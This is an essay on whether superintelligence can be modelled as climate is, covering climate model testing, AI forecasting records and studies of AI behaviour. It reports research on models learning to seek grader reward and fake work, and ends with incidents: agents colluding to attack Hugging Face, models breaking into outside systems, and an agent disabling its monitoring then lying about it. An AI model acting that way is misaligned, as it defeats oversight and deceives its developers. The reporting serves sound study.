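A model of behavior would have to predict what a system learns to pursue. One long-standing worry is that a system trained on rewards might learn to pursue the reward itself, and do what its grader scores highly instead of what its users want. The two aims are hard to tell apart because a good grader usually rewards useful work.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to distinguish models that follow their grader's preferences from models that follow those of their users or developers. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained each version on invented documents to teach it that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then tested whose preference it followed.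 Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

This design is good because every version comes from the same run, so the differences between them mostly reflect how much reinforcement learning they had received. But the result describes one model and one run. In a first attempt to repeat it elsewhere, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

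The failure means that nobody can yet state a general rule, such as how much reward-seeking a given amount of training produces. It doesn't refute the o3 result, because Vigji did the work during a training course and Olmo 3 may have received too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that might lead to a model of superintelligence. It describes mathematically why some traits of an AI model become more common during reinforcement learning, and which training pressures are responsible. The researchers want measurements to replace the verbal arguments that dominate this debate, and they tested the framework on several training set-ups.

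A simpler textbook formula for selection gives the basic idea. Suppose a trait, such as checking what the grader wants before starting, appears in a fraction p of a model's attempts. Then one round of training changes p by roughly

change in p = s × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where s is the strength of each training step. With s at 1, a trait present in 10% of attempts that earns 0.8 instead of 0.6 grows by 1.8 percentage points (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2). A trait that never appears can't spread, however well it would pay.

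Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, for the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across all tasks. If 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind can be rewarded in 100 steps, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be rewarded in all 1,000. Developers vary their training to make models more broadly useful, but this may also encourage reward-seeking.

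This prediction is the kind of claim Cowen said was missing. It links a decision by developers to a change in behavior, and an experiment can disprove it. However, the framework describes how common a trait becomes in training, but not how a system with that trait would behave with abilities and opportunities that were absent from its training.

### What would hold beyond today's systems

The extrapolated warming trend in the last section was unreliable because it contained no principle that had to hold in a new climate. The same test applies to each of these candidates, and they do have some parts that don't depend on a fit to data.

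| Candidate | Capability | Conduct | Part that would still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | How well a model predicts text | Not covered | Loss has a floor |
| GATE | Share of tasks that AI can do | Not covered | Economic accounting |
| Carlsmith and MTAIR | Estimated by judgment | Estimated by judgment | Rules of probability |
| Oversight curves | Taken from ratings | Assumes evasion and gives the chance of stopping it | Rules of probability |
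| Training dynamics | Not covered | Which traits spread in training | Selection by reward |

Scaling laws, GATE and the timeline model behind *AI 2027* are all models of AI capability. Only the work on training dynamics starts to derive how an AI behaves from something its developers do.

The floor in the scaling law comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem that text has a certain amount of unpredictability, and that no predictor, superintelligent or not, can average a lower loss than that. The theorem doesn't give the floor's value, which is why two fits could disagree about it, and it doesn't limit what a system near the floor can do. By 杨's account, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the floor is for real text, and that small improvements close to it might bring large gains in intelligence.

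Yasaman Bahri and colleagues also try to derive the exponents in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, connecting them to the geometry of the training data. If this explanation holds for frontier models, extrapolating loss would be more reliable, but forecasters would still have to predict skills from loss.

Selection by reward is the closest equivalent here to the conservation laws in a climate model. Any training method that makes well-rewarded behaviour more common will spread the traits that go with high reward, however capable the system becomes. But climate modellers know from physics, before they fit anything, that extra CO2 warms the planet, while nobody can use the selection formula to predict which way traits will change until the rewards are specified.

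In an invented example, honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, while faked work earns 0.9 if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader catches it. Training then reduces faking if the grader catches more than a third of the fakes, and encourages it if the grader catches fewer. Faking earns an average of 0.45 when half the fakes are caught, and 0.81 when only a tenth are. The oversight experiments suggest that catch rates drop as the gap in ability grows, so the same training method could make a weaker system more honest and a stronger one less so. A developer who had tested only systems whose fakes were caught more than a third of the time would have seen only improvement.

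## How climate models are tested

Climate modellers face a milder version of that developer's problem. Every climate measured with instruments is close to today's, so a model could fit all those measurements and still be wrong about a much warmer one. Researchers therefore also check old projections against the warming that came later, and run models on climates from the distant past.

### Old projections and later warming

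An old projection is a fairer test than a hindcast because nobody could have tuned the model to temperatures that hadn't happened yet. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with five temperature records. Each comparison runs from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. A projection passed if its difference from the observed warming was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

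Ten of the 17 passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

But a projection can miss because its emissions scenario was wrong, even if the model was right. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming came with each unit of radiative forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled CO2, in watts per square metre. The result is roughly how much the planet will have warmed by the time CO2 has doubled, before the ocean has finished warming.

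Suppose a model projects 1 °C of warming from an extra 2 watts of forcing, but forcing rises by only 1.5 watts and the world warms by 0.75 °C. The projection is a third too high, and the error comes from the scenario's forcing, because the model and the world both warm by 0.5 °C per watt. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA, which featured in testimony to the US Congress that year. The group thought Scenario B was perhaps the most plausible of its three scenarios, but that scenario overestimated warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing also rose 27% faster than the actual forcing, mainly because the group overestimated future levels of methane and halocarbons (a family of industrial gases).

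Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high. Some of that difference arises because the model's figures are air temperatures, while the observed records use water temperatures over the ocean, which lowers the observed trend by about 7%. The remaining difference is within the uncertainty. The wrong scenario explains a little over half of the overestimate, and the model may have been slightly too sensitive.

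Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Two errors that cancelled out |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Climate sensitivity far too low |
| Hansen's group, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 | Forcing rose too fast |
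| Hansen's group, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 | Forcing flat after 2000 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Forcing rose 55% too fast |

Mitchell's projection was nearly perfect on temperature because two errors offset each other. It ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made the response too strong, and it included only CO2, which made the forcing too weak. Anyone who checked only the temperature would have ranked the projection among the best.

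The second test doesn't work for Scenario C because the ocean keeps warming for decades after the forcing levels off. The ratio of warming to forcing therefore rises even if the model is sound.

The increase from 10 passes to 14 overstates the improvement, since the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures. The second test is easier to pass because scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperature, which widens the error margins. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection passed it with a skill score of only 0.51, compared with 0.84 on temperature. The 17 projections also aren't independent, since five of them come from two papers by Hansen's group.

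The record is still impressive. Modellers in the early 1970s projected warming when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, and the projections as a whole had no consistent bias towards too much or too little warming. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for global temperature, but the test covers only about 1 °C of warming.

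### The ice age and the Eocene

The Earth has been much colder and much hotter than it is now. At the peak of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. In the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, the poles had no ice.

To test a model against a past climate, modellers enter the continents, ice sheets, vegetation and greenhouse gases of the time and run the model until its temperature settles. They then compare the result with estimates from fossil leaves, pollen and the chemistry of ancient shells. *Modeling Past Hothouse Climates as a Means for Assessing Earth System Models* (Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner, 2024) estimates that the early Eocene averaged 28.3 °C, give or take 2.5 °C, with four to nine times the preindustrial level of CO2. Hothouse climates like this were usually more than 10 °C warmer than today.

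CESM2, one of the leading models of the last IPCC round, came from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Its climate sensitivity was 5.3 °C, compared with 4.2 °C for its predecessor. It failed badly when Zhu and colleagues used it to simulate the early Eocene in 2020. The simulated global average temperature was at least 6 °C too high, and tropical land temperatures went above 55 °C, according to UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020). Plants can't photosynthesise at 55 °C, yet fossils show that rainforests grew in the tropics at the time.

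CESM2 also made the ice age too cold. In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021), Zhu and other researchers found that it simulated more than 11 °C of global cooling, more than the geological evidence indicates or the older model simulated. An oversensitive model should err in both directions, because it exaggerates the response to any change in forcing. NCAR, which built CESM2, calls the model's high sensitivity "unrealistic" on its page about the simulation.

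Clouds were the main cause of the excess cooling. *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* traces it to new formulas for cloud droplets and ice, and identifies an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles in clouds. Yet the clouds in this series of models had matched satellite observations better with each version, so a modeller who looked only at present-day clouds would have had good reason to trust CESM2 more than its predecessors.

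Zhu and colleagues later compared three generations of the model. They ran CESM2 on a coarser grid, which raised its sensitivity to 6.1 °C.

| Model | Climate sensitivity today (°C) | CO2 in the Eocene run, relative to preindustrial | Eocene temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCSM4 | 3.2 | 6 times | 23.8 |
| CESM1 | 4.2 | 6 times | 29.9 |
| CESM2 | 6.1 | 3 times | 32.5 |
| Geological estimate | – | 4 to 9 times | 25.8–30.8 |

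CESM2 was too hot even with less CO2 than the Eocene had. But CCSM4, whose sensitivity is closest to the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C, was too cold. A sensitivity of 3 °C could still be right for today's climate, because all three models become more sensitive as they warm, at different rates. Across the wider group of models that have simulated the Eocene, sensitivity has no clear relationship with simulated Eocene temperature. Researchers can use the test to identify models with extreme sensitivities, including one of only 1.8 °C, but not to choose between moderate ones.

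The geological estimates can be wrong too. For decades, models had trouble reproducing the small temperature difference between the Eocene's tropics and its poles, partly because early chemical records put the tropical seas at about today's temperature or colder. Better-preserved fossils and new methods now give 33–37 °C, much closer to what the models produce.

### Three lines of evidence on sensitivity

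*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, combined evidence from feedback physics, measured warming and past climates. The IPCC later used all three as well. The paper applied Bayes' theorem, which starts with a probability for each possible sensitivity and multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that sensitivity were correct.

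A simplified example with invented numbers shows why combining evidence helps. Suppose climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 5 °C, and each value is equally likely before we consider the evidence. The table shows how probable each piece of evidence is at each value, relative to its probability at 3 °C.

| Sensitivity | Feedback physics | Measured warming | Past climates | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
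| 2 °C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 3 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 89% |
| 5 °C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 5% |

Together, the three kinds of evidence make both extremes unlikely, though none is decisive alone. The multiplication is valid only if the errors in each kind are independent of the errors in the others. If the same mistake about clouds affected all three, 89% would be far too high.

"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" (2020) found that a sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of its three lines of evidence, and that the cooling during the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C. It gave a likely range of 2.6–3.9 °C. The IPCC relied on this work in 2021 but chose a slightly wider range.

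Because the method keeps the lines of evidence separate, other researchers can revise one and recalculate. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2024) revised the evidence from the ice age. The ice sheets had concentrated ocean cooling in the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where more low cloud formed and reflected more sunlight. The planet therefore cooled more than it would have from a similar forcing by CO2 alone, and earlier estimates had overstated the sensitivity to CO2. Correcting for this gave a best estimate of 2.9 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.4–3.5 °C.

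### Hot models

Other CMIP6 models besides CESM2 were also oversensitive. About 18% of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). Earlier IPCC reports had mostly used the average of all the models, a practice sometimes called "model democracy". That had worked reasonably well because the models' range happened to match the other evidence.

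The IPCC weighted the CMIP6 climate models by how well they matched past warming and also used its separate assessment of climate sensitivity. The resulting projections of warming in 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario.

This solved the problem only for global temperature and sea level. Someone studying rainfall in Kenya still had to use the full models, and many researchers kept averaging all of them. Carbon Brief suggests leaving out models whose response to steadily rising CO2 is outside the IPCC's likely range, which removes about 40% of them. Another option is to compare the models' climates at the same level of warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when each model reaches it. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early, but its rainfall at that level may still be realistic.

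In a 2022 letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues objected to setting the hot models aside. Carbon Brief also considers these models useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, since the IPCC could not exclude a sensitivity above 5 °C. How much weight to give them depends on the question. Someone planning a sea wall might want to use the hot models, while someone estimating average crop losses probably shouldn't give them full weight.

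If researchers use past warming to weight or tune models, a good match with that warming is no longer independent evidence that the models are accurate. Researchers then need to test the weighted models against new observations, or against older climates that played no part in the weighting.

### What current models get wrong

Global temperature is one of the easier things to get right. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed how well models reproduce 27 observed trends. They counted ten as successes, including global temperature, marine heatwaves and total water vapour in the air. In seven more, the models had the right direction but doubtful size or causes. Six were clear failures, and four were too uncertain to judge. These are some of the failures:

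| Trend | In most models | In observations |
|---|---|---|
| Surface of the tropical Pacific | The east warms faster than the west | The west has warmed faster |
| Surface of the Southern Ocean | Warming | Slight cooling since 1979 |
| Moisture in the air of dry regions | Rising | No rise on average |
| Winter jet stream over the North Atlantic | Little strengthening | Clear strengthening since 1951 |
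| Summers in western and central Europe | Heat extremes increase | Heat extremes increase faster |

The models' failure to reproduce the observed trend in the Pacific is probably their most serious. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend as strong as the best estimate of the observed one. The pattern of ocean warming affects clouds, which affect how much the whole planet warms, so an error in the pattern could also cause errors in projections of global warming.

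Models can also match a trend for the wrong reasons. In the CMIP5 generation, simulations matched the observed rate of Arctic sea ice loss only when they overestimated global warming.

Some apparent failures of the models turned out to be errors in the observations. Researchers once thought extreme winter cold was becoming more common in the Northern Hemisphere, contrary to the models. The increase disappeared when a later study accounted for changes in where weather stations reported. Simpson and colleagues add that a failure is probably easier to publish than a success, and that anyone who checks enough trends will find some failures by chance.

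The Earth's energy imbalance, N in the energy balance equation, is a newer problem. It is the net heat flow into the planet, and satellites have measured it since 2001. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that it has grown faster than the CMIP6 model average. In 2023 it was higher than in any model they plotted for that year, although some models reached similar values in other years.

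Myhre and colleagues then split the imbalance into the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates, both of which had increased strongly. In models with a low climate sensitivity, both increased too little, and every model with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or less was outside the satellite range. They concluded more cautiously that a sensitivity as low as 2.5 °C is unlikely. The satellite result is hard to reconcile with the ice-age result, because about half of Cooper and colleagues' revised estimate lies below 2.93 °C. At least one of the two studies will probably need correcting.

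The record global heat of 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence about the models, because two years are too few to test a projection of long-term warming. Global temperature reached 1.47 °C above the late 19th century in 2024, but natural swings such as El Niño can easily move it by a tenth of a degree or more. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* treats 15 years as the shortest reasonable period for comparing trends. The growth in the energy imbalance covers more than 20 years, so it is a better reason to think the models are missing something.

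### What a good match proves

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about how strongly a successful test supports a model. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify, or prove true, a model of a natural system. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. A model of groundwater or climate depends on incomplete measurements and partly understood processes.

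They also objected to "validation", because the word suggests that a model represents the real world accurately. A match with observations can't establish that, since a different model might match equally well, or two errors might cancel out. If someone promises to stay at home and write when it rains, finding them at their desk doesn't prove that it is raining. A match can confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable. Confirmation is stronger when the observations are numerous and varied, but it is always partial.

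Mitchell's 1970 projection is a nearly perfect example of their point about cancelling errors. But it also shows a limit to their pessimistic claim that there is often no way to know that errors have cancelled, because Hausfather and colleagues found this case by measuring an intermediate step, the forcing. The more steps of a calculation researchers can measure separately, the fewer errors can go undetected.

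The logical argument is sound, but it applies to every scientific claim, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge, so it gives no reason to trust CESM1 over CESM2. Their remark about variety is more useful. Elisabeth Lloyd argued similarly in *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker 2009) that a model gains extra support by fitting several different variables. Varied tests exposed the problem with CESM2, which fitted today's clouds well but failed on two very different climates.

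David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that projections for the late 21st century describe a state of the climate nobody has observed, so researchers can neither calibrate a model for that state nor confirm that it works there. They thought the spread between models should count only as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because all the models could share the same flaw.

The Eocene runs support this warning. At four times the preindustrial CO2 level, CESM2 gained heat at an increasing rate as it warmed, until the program crashed. CESM1, which fits the Eocene well at six times the preindustrial level, did the same at eleven times. Models from four other groups also showed runaway warming, at four or six times. Zhu and colleagues blame the models' treatment of clouds and radiation, because the geological record shows no sign of such a runaway. In a hot period about 56 million years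 ago, the planet was stable at around 34 °C with roughly seven times the preindustrial CO2.

The tropical Pacific supports Stainforth's point about the spread, since almost all the models are wrong there in the same direction. For global temperature, however, the spread between CMIP6 models was too wide at the top, and researchers had good grounds to narrow it because the future climate has things in common with past climates that left evidence, such as the ice age and the Eocene. Stainforth and colleagues were right that nobody can test a model on the year 2100, but these past climates are a partial substitute.

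The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017) that researchers should test hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is good enough for a particular use, rather than ask whether the model itself is confirmed. Her *Model Evaluation* (2020) develops this into a general view known as adequacy for purpose. Climate scientists' treatment of the hot models fits this view. As *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) points out, they gave some CMIP6 models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

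Parker's view makes Stainforth's problem smaller, because a model can be good enough for some uses and not others, but it doesn't remove the problem. Judging whether a model is good enough for 2100 still requires knowing which of its errors will matter then, and CESM2's cloud formulas looked like an improvement until researchers tested them on the ice age.

### Which uses the record supports

The case for trusting climate models is strongest for global average temperature over the rest of the century. Past projections of it have mostly been right, and it is governed mainly by the conservation of energy. The CMIP7 scenarios reach between 1.6 and 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, well within the range of temperatures between the last ice age and the Eocene. A model that simulates both periods reasonably well is unlikely to be very wrong about temperatures between them, although both periods are better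 evidence about how much the planet warms than about how fast.

Regional projections are less reliable than global ones, to a degree that depends on the place and the variable. The models reproduce Arctic warming well. But heat extremes in western Europe have increased faster than in most simulations, so a hospital planner in Paris who relied on the models would probably prepare for too few dangerous heatwaves. The models also simulate humidity in dry regions poorly, which affects farmers there.

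The projections with the least support are those of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate changes abruptly or can't easily recover. None of the comparisons with old projections tested a tipping point. In 2019, Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated a small patch of low cloud over a subtropical ocean in fine detail and found that, with enough warming, the cloud suddenly broke up. Global models' grid cells are far too large to simulate the turbulence that holds such clouds together, so these models could project a century of smooth warming and miss a threshold like this.

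## What could serve as an observational record for superintelligence

Nobody can measure a superintelligence yet, so AI researchers have nothing like the temperature record. They do have rough counterparts to the evidence that climate modellers use: old forecasts of AI progress that they can now check, observations of how current systems behave, and cases that resemble superintelligence in some way.

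### Two panels of forecasters

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Thirty-eight of the questions now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

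| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but not new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of CO2 from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000.

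Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

The most important result for superintelligence is that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so short-term accuracy gives little basis for deciding whose views on extinction to trust. Judging long-term predictions by short-term accuracy works better for climate models, because the same equations produce the projected warming for 2020 and 2100. A person who predicts test scores well may use different reasoning about whether AI will kill everyone.

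*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. One question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which people had solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

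LEAP's *AI for Science* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered that wave of questions in August and September 2025. The event happened about a year later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. The agents took 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that the Lean community certified it the next day.

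The experts' 60% was correctly above half, but they probably expected the event far too late. If they had spread the 60% evenly over 15 years, they would have given the first year a chance of about 4%. Judgments from much closer to the event were no better. In August 2026, Anthropic described a failed attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which had produced progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. That was fair as a description of the mathematics, but the proof came three months later.

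The panel's later forecasts had a similar problem. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a new Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts still gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

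On one question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, the panel forecast what panelists would say in 2030 rather than what would be true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its description of the results after a reader pointed this out.

### Measuring the pace

The most widely used measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the same task length that the OECD used. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI systems attempt them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a curve to each system's results. One way to write it is:

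chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the system has a 50% chance of success. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and a horizon of 25 minutes for 80% success. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task.

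METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. It added that they might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate relied on only six data points. Later models have stayed on the faster trend. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports a similar speed-up in Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score.

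The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis, allowing for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

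A degree of warming is the same amount at any temperature, but equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

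The tests are also nearly too easy for the best systems. After a January revision, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in mid-January that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with so few long tasks, the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since the previous model, and the high end more than three and a half doublings.

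METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, AI models designed tests for other AI models, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The steep trend therefore applies to work that a computer can check, and may overstate progress on work that requires judgment.

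### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn trends like these into a dated story. It describes how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027, and it has two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, so it is closer to a forecast than to a scenario in the IPCC's sense. Their most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their median dates were somewhat later.

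The pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), among other things, that the curve for time horizons fitted METR's past measurements poorly, which amounts to failing a hindcast. The accelerating version of the curve, like the OECD's rule for Progress Accelerates, reaches tasks of unlimited length by a fixed date. That date hardly depends on whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one hour, which is odd for a forecast based on measured task lengths.

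Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded the predictions for 2025 themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to 75% in July 2026 when they had more data. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
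| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |

They usefully wrote predictions precise enough to grade, but they did the grading themselves, and an outsider might make different choices. They report that averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% for the original data.

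Their forecasts then moved both later and earlier. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected coding to be automated in late 2029, but in April he moved the date to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below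 4%.

### Wrong inputs or a wrong model?

Climate researchers can measure radiative forcing separately from warming, so they can tell whether a projection failed because of its scenario or its model. A similar check of *AI 2027* shows errors in several places.

The first error was in the graph. Actual time horizons for 80% success advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that Kokotajlo and colleagues published, but Lifland and Kokotajlo say that they had graphed the wrong curve. The horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model at *AI 2027*'s speed. Someone who checked only the published graph would have wrongly attributed its error to the model.

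The April revision changed both an input and the model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time, an input that METR's measurements can correct, from 5.5 months to 4. He also changed the model by cutting the time horizon a system would need to automate coding from three years to one. In a rough calculation that assumes steady doublings from 1.5 hours and a 2,000-hour working year, the two changes bring the projected date for automating coding forward by about 24 months. The faster doubling accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of that.

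The required horizon would be hard to measure, because nobody has seen an AI system replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

The November surprise was at least partly an error in the model, and Lifland and colleagues treat it as one, though they couldn't settle on a cause. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the loop into three steps: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson concluded that the first step was much stronger than expected. The evidence on the second changed less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still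 slow the whole loop later.

This is the right kind of analysis, but the measurements are much weaker than those for climate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, but only 1.4 times as fast when all developers' models were included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so few people can recheck METR's figure the way anyone can recheck an estimate of radiative forcing.

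Even a perfect record of these forecasts would mainly test predictions of what AI can do. A forecaster could correctly predict the month superintelligence arrives and still not know what it would do.

### How current systems behave

Evidence about how AI systems behave comes from tests and, since the summer of 2026, from a series of real incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) examined one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation was scored.

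Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it described. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that an OpenAI agent weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

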